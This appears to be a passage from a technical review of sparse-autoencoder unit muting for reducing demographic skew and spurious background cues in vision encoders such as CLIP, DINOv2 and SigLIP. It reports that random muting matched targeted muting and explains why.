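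Muting gender units and muting random units reduced gender skew by nearly the same amount, with scores of 13.9 and 14.1 at $\alpha$ = 0.6. Nearly all of the image encoder's improvement in gender skew therefore came from replacing the vector with its reconstruction, not from muting. The same could have happened in Ahsan and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers.

Reconstruction can reduce skew just by losing information, since a search that returned random faces would have almost no skew. The autoencoder, which was trained on faces, did lose a lot of information. On ImageNette, a set of ten easy object classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 99.5% with the original vector to 97.5% at $\alpha$ = 0.6 and 59.1% at $\alpha$ = 1.

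The selection rule may explain why muting the gender units had so little effect. A unit active on 95% of women and 85% of men passes the rule, although it hardly distinguishes the two. Muting the age units lowered age skew by 17 points more than random muting did, and muting the race units lowered racial skew by 14 points more. But muting the age units also lowered gender skew more than muting the gender units did, and it raised racial skew. An and colleagues found that 10 of their 25 age units responded mostly to one gender.

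Some units combined features. In an autoencoder trained on CelebA, a unit selected for "female" also responded to hairstyle. In a CelebA task with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue, muting such a unit could remove part of the evidence the classifier needs.

### Encoders that ignore the background

Some pretrained encoders may not need their spurious-cue units muted. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) planned to score autoencoders by how well muting removed the Waterbirds cue. They trained linear probes on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, using the skewed training images. None of the three seemed to pick up the cue, so they dropped the test.

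Dhimoila and colleagues used a version of the Spurious Correlation Removal score, which measures the share of the lost accuracy that muting recovers. If the cue lowers accuracy by only one point, a chance difference of half a point changes the score by 0.5, so the results are mostly noise. They give no group accuracies and don't know why the encoders ignored the background. But Kuhn and colleagues' transformer reached about 90% on the worst group without repair, which also suggests little reliance on the cue.

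DINOv2 can still learn the shortcut if every training image fits it. When Fel and colleagues trained the whole encoder on birds whose background always matched, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. The standard Waterbirds training set includes 240 birds on the wrong background, which may be enough for a head on a strong encoder to learn that the bird matters more.

SigLIP shows the clearest contrast between zero-shot classification and training a head on a frozen encoder. Its zero-shot worst-group accuracy in the DIAL experiments was 61.37%, but the background seemed to have little effect on a head trained on skewed bird images. The two results may come from different versions of SigLIP, but the comparison suggests that the class sentences cause much of the zero-shot error. If labelled training images are available, it therefore makes sense to try an ordinary linear head on a strong frozen encoder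 before training an autoencoder to repair it.
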